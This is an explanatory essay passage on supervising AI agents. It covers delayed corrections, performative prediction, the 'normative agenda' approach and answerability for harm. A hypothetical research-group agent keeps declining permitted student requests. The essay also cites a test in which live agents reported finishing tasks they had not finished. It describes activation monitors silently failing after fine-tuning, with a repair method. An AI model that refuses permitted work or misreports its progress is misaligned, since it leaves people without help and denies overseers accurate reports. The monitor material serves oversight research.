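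If she approved every action herself, she would lose the time that the agent was supposed to save. Checking the totals instead would show her the pattern only after students had gone without supervision. Suppose the agent declines five of ten student requests in a week and eight of 40 requests from everyone else. If it treated both groups alike, students would receive at least five of the 13 refusals about 7% of the time, so one such week proves little. After four similar weeks, the probability is less than one in 1,000. By then the agent has declined 20 student requests, 12 more than if it had declined them at the same rate as the others.

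Checking each refusal as it happened might not have revealed the problem any sooner, because each one looked reasonable on its own. Some patterns are visible only in aggregate review. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which overseers monitor across many decisions over days or weeks.

Some of this review can happen before anyone is harmed. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out an agent's instructions in simulations or a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the real one. The group leader could run the agent on last month's messages and count the refusals without any student losing a meeting, but she would catch only the patterns she thought to count.

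### Corrections that overshoot

Reviewers who work from old logs can also correct too much. Suppose *x* measures how far a learning assistant's hints are from what its tutors want, where 1 is too generous, −1 is too stingy and 0 is right. Each week, the course adjusts the assistant in proportion to the error in the logs:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* × *x*(*t* − *d*)

Here *k* is the strength of the correction and *d* is the age of the logs in weeks. Let *k* be 1.2, which is slightly too strong, and let the error start at 1. If the logs are current (*d* = 0), the error runs 1, −0.2, 0.04 and soon disappears. If the logs are a week old (*d* = 1) and the error was also 1 the week before, it runs 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, and the swings keep growing.

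The trouble starts with the second correction. The hints already give slightly too little help, but the tutors are reading logs from when the hints gave too much, so the course reduces the help further.

This is only an analogy with one variable. Reviewers rarely correct by a fixed proportion, and some fixes can't overshoot. For example, Anthropic could not overcorrect when it stopped sending requests to the wrong servers. The analogy fits better when people adjust something by degrees, such as an alert threshold or the weight of a reward signal. Cursor avoids training on old logs for the same reason.

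Smaller corrections restore stability. With *k* = 0.5 and week-old logs, the error runs 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0 and dies out. With *k* = 0.25, it never overshoots. Longer delays require smaller corrections. The error dies out only if *k* is below 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-week delay, 0.62 with two weeks and 0.15 with ten.

A small correction leaves more of the original fault in place, so it is a poor choice if the fault is dangerous. The course could instead make the full correction and then wait for logs that reflect it. If it corrects only every other week, with *k* still at 1.2, the error runs 1, −0.2, −0.2, 0.04.

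### Models that change the data they learn from

A model in use can influence the outcomes by which people later judge it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default. The extra interest makes default more likely, which makes the prediction look right.

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default if the model predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate because the bank charges more interest. If the model predicts 10%, then 15% default. The bank retrains the model on this result, so it predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the predictions approach 20%, where they match the outcomes and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point "performatively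 stable". An auditor who compared its predictions with the outcomes would find them accurate on average, although half the defaults come from the interest the bank charged because of those predictions.

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining reaches a stable model. Each round chooses the model that has the lowest average loss on the data produced under the previous one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

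θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss (a measure of error), and *D*(θₜ) is the distribution of data that results from using model θₜ. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can shift for a given change in the model. The minimum curvature of the loss, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one. The third constant, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5.

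If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that this is not guaranteed. Decisions based on a cutoff are a common reason the condition fails, because a tiny change in a prediction can then have a large effect. For example, public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin that the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

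In an extreme version, a school helps students if the model gives them a 50% chance of graduating or less. Everyone who gets help graduates, and nobody else does. If the model predicts that one year's students will fail, the school helps them and they all graduate. The retrained model then predicts success, so the school doesn't help the next year's students, and they all fail. Retraining each year makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

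Farina and Perdomo show that a developer can get a stable result, however people respond, by choosing at random among the successive models that a suitable learning method produces. One such method is to retrain on all the data so far, not just the latest. At the imaginary school, the predictions then run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach 0.5. But the school still helps only every other year's students, so the students are no better off now that the predictions are stable.

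*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition for cases where only some of the data responds to the model. If a quarter of the data never responds, retraining can tolerate a sensitivity a third higher. But outside events can move the stable point while the developer is trying to reach it. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), earlier research found that updating the model at a different pace from the resulting changes in the data can also stabilise learning, much as correcting every other week did for the hints.

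Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, finds that retraining can converge even if the model's influence is very strong. His example is a website that promotes videos with a high predicted watch time, which makes people watch them for longer. Retraining with a penalty on large predictions gives:

next prediction = (quality + influence × current prediction) ÷ (1 + penalty)

Suppose a video's quality is worth ten minutes of watching, and each predicted minute adds another 1.2. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of 2.4, they settle at about 4.5 minutes, so the penalty makes retraining stable, as smaller corrections did for the hints. But 4.5 minutes is far too low as a forecast, because people actually watch for about 15.5. The site still ranks videos correctly by quality if the predictions influence watching equally for every video.

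The goblin calculation had the same form, and there removing the reward did the work of the penalty.

A stable model can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges to the worst possible model, the one with the highest error on the data that results from its use. The loan model isn't the worst possible, but the bank would have a lower error if it predicted no risk for anyone. Only 10% of borrowers would then default, and the average squared error would be 0.10 instead of 0.16. Retraining leads away from this model because, given a 10% default rate, predicting 10% fits the data better than predicting zero.

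The bank also normally learns whether people repay only if it lent to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can push the model in the wrong direction and undermine the guarantee that retraining converges.

A reviewer can ask whether these borrowers would have defaulted anyway, which retraining does not test. The bank could find out by charging a few of them, chosen at random, the rate for borrowers with no predicted risk. In the example, 10% of those few would default. Hospitals face a similar question when treatment changes the outcomes that their sepsis alerts predict.

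Hardt offers an easier check that only requires comparing successive models. The bank's predictions rose by 5 points and then by 2.5, so each point added to the predicted default rate raises the actual rate by half a point, and the bank can calculate the stable level of 20% without further retraining. This works only if nothing else that affects defaults changed in the meantime.

### Monitors that stop working after an update

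Retraining can also break the tools people use to supervise a model. One such tool is an activation monitor, a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers, or activations, to detect things like harmful requests. Developers train the monitor on one version of a model and may leave it unchanged when they update the model.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He trained monitors to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. He then applied up to 12 updates to each model and ran the old monitors on the updated models. With six layers of each model and five versions of each monitor, this came to 2,520 tests.

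The two main kinds of update were quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further, in this study with LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on. Duan measured each monitor's AUC, the measure of discrimination used for the sepsis models. He counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a monitor as unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

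| Update | Tests | Big drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantisation | 480 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | 240 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation that takes activations into account | 120 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the model's weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The monitors for personal information were the most fragile, with a big drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the monitors that separated safe requests from unsafe ones. They also had the lowest scores before the updates (a median AUC of 0.85), so a smaller drop would make them unusable.

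Fine-tuning had mostly preserved the information the monitors needed, but had moved it to where the old monitors no longer detected it correctly. When Duan trained new monitors on the updated models in 42 cases, the new monitors typically recovered 98% of the lost performance.

He therefore tried a repair that needed no labelled data. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, calculated how to convert the new activations into the old format, and gave the converted numbers to the old monitor. In a further set of 216 tests, 105 monitors needed no repair, and this method repaired all of the other 111. He counted a monitor as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC, which is a fairly lenient standard, but the monitors for personal information and harmful requests returned to about their original level.

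Developers who want to use this method have to keep the old model. They also have to recheck the monitor after each update, because a broken one may stop raising alarms. Duan recommends a recheck after any fine-tuning and spot checks after quantisation. He tested only two small models, so the failure rates may not apply to larger commercial ones. Monitors that read text, such as the one OpenAI runs on its coding agents, are easier to reuse after an update but have no access to the model's internal state.

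Some of the reviewers' other findings remain valid after an update. The reviewers have to estimate the failure rate again, but if the tutors agree that a certain hint reveals too much, that judgement still holds, and the reviewers can test the next version on the same conversation.

### Setting the limits in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that people overseeing AI agents need anticipatory oversight as well as review. The person who delegates work to an agent, whom they call the principal, writes down in advance how it should behave. This "normative agenda" has four kinds of content. For the research group's agent, it might include:

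- purposes: deal with routine correspondence and protect time for research;
- authorisation boundaries: never forward an unpublished manuscript without permission;
- considerations: students have a special claim on a supervisor's time;
- escalation triggers: ask before declining a third student request in one week.

In the earlier example, the last rule would have brought the group leader in after two refusals instead of 20. The rule also shows how the two modes of oversight depend on each other, since a limit set in advance determines when a person has to step in.

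She is unlikely to think of that rule on the first day. Baum and colleagues expect her to rely partly on the ordinary duties of her role, such as confidentiality and mentoring, and to discover others by inspecting what the agent did. She may not realise how much she cares about access for students until she sees a week of refusals. Inspection can also reveal cases the agenda left open, or give students a chance to object. She then revises the agenda and starts the next round. Some checks can happen within a session, others at the end of a day or after many weeks.

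Anticipatory oversight therefore keeps some of the weaknesses of after-the-fact review. The agent can still cause unforeseen harm in the first round, and the group leader learns about it afterwards. The revised agenda also has to reach the agent quickly. Baum and colleagues say the process can't work if every revision requires full retraining.

They identify four ways it can fail:

| Failure | What it might look like in the research group | Who has to answer |
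|---|---|---|
| Specification | The group leader leaves students out of the agenda | The group leader |
| Translation | The software reduces "students have a special claim" to a rule that misses most of their requests | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent keeps declining student requests despite a clear limit | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the records, or the software makes them unreadable | The group leader, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

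Compliance failures already occur. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents in which some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. They conclude that current agents don't seem to meet the requirements they set out in any demanding sense. They say that if a high-risk agent needs anticipatory oversight, people should postpone using it until it can meet those requirements. They think their approach is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but leave open whether using an agent that falls short would break the law.

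### The illusion of control

A written agenda and regular inspection reports can make an agent look well supervised even if nothing written in them affects the agent. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Baum and colleagues accept that an organisation could turn their method into "oversight theatre". They believe that a properly reasoned agenda and records that people can check against it would make the pretence easier to spot but would not prevent it.

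Their definition of successful control, that an agent tracks an agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda does, suggests a more direct test. The group leader could run the agent twice on the same old messages, with and without the rule about students. If the rule should have applied to some of them but the agent declines the same requests both times, the rule has no effect. She could also check how often an inspection has led to a revision of the agenda. If none has in a year, the agenda may be very good, but it's more likely that nobody is reading the logs.

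### Who answers for harm during the lag

Suppose the group leader wrote a careful agenda and read the records every week, but a student still lost months of supervision for a reason nobody could have foreseen. On many accounts of responsibility, no one is responsible, because no one was at fault. Baum and colleagues disagree. On their view, which uses the concept of strict moral answerability that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, had developed earlier, the group leader owes the student an explanation even though the leader did nothing wrong.

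She can be answerable in this sense without being to blame. She might justify what happened, for example by showing that the agent was right to put an urgent deadline first, or she might admit that the agenda was inadequate but explain why she couldn't reasonably have known. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither. The student has a right to ask even if no one can reconstruct the agent's reasons.

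The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. If the group leader couldn't have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity at the time. Kiener replies that she had one earlier, when she decided which precautions to take. This seems right for the kinds of harm her role requires her to guard against. It is less convincing for harms so unusual that no one could have designed a precaution for them. Baum and colleagues limit her answerability to the scope of her role.

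Baum and colleagues' account can be applied to the correction lag, though they don't discuss it. Suppose the agent starts turning students away in week 1. The group leader notices in week 4 and changes the agenda, but the agent ignores the change until the provider releases an update in week 10.

For the first four weeks, the group leader has to answer for the agenda and for how carefully she inspected the results. If both were reasonable, she owes an explanation but doesn't deserve blame. From week 4 to week 10, the provider has to answer for software that didn't follow the agenda. The group leader is still answerable, because she knew about the fault and could have answered student requests herself as a stopgap. If she didn't, her excuse is much weaker than before she noticed the fault. A stopgap therefore affects who deserves blame as well as how much harm occurs.

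The provider and the group leader can both be fully answerable for the same refusal. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that holding one party more responsible makes the other less so. This view is useful during a long lag, when each organisation could otherwise blame the other's delay. But someone still has to decide whom the student should approach first, and she needs a recognised right to ask and the means to use it.

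An explanation also doesn't give the student her months of supervision back. Baum and colleagues leave open who should compensate her and how. Their account covers a single person supervising one or more agents, and they say it would need further work before it could apply to an institution. An institution supervised the system in most of the cases where a correction took months, including OpenAI's agents and the hospitals' sepsis model.
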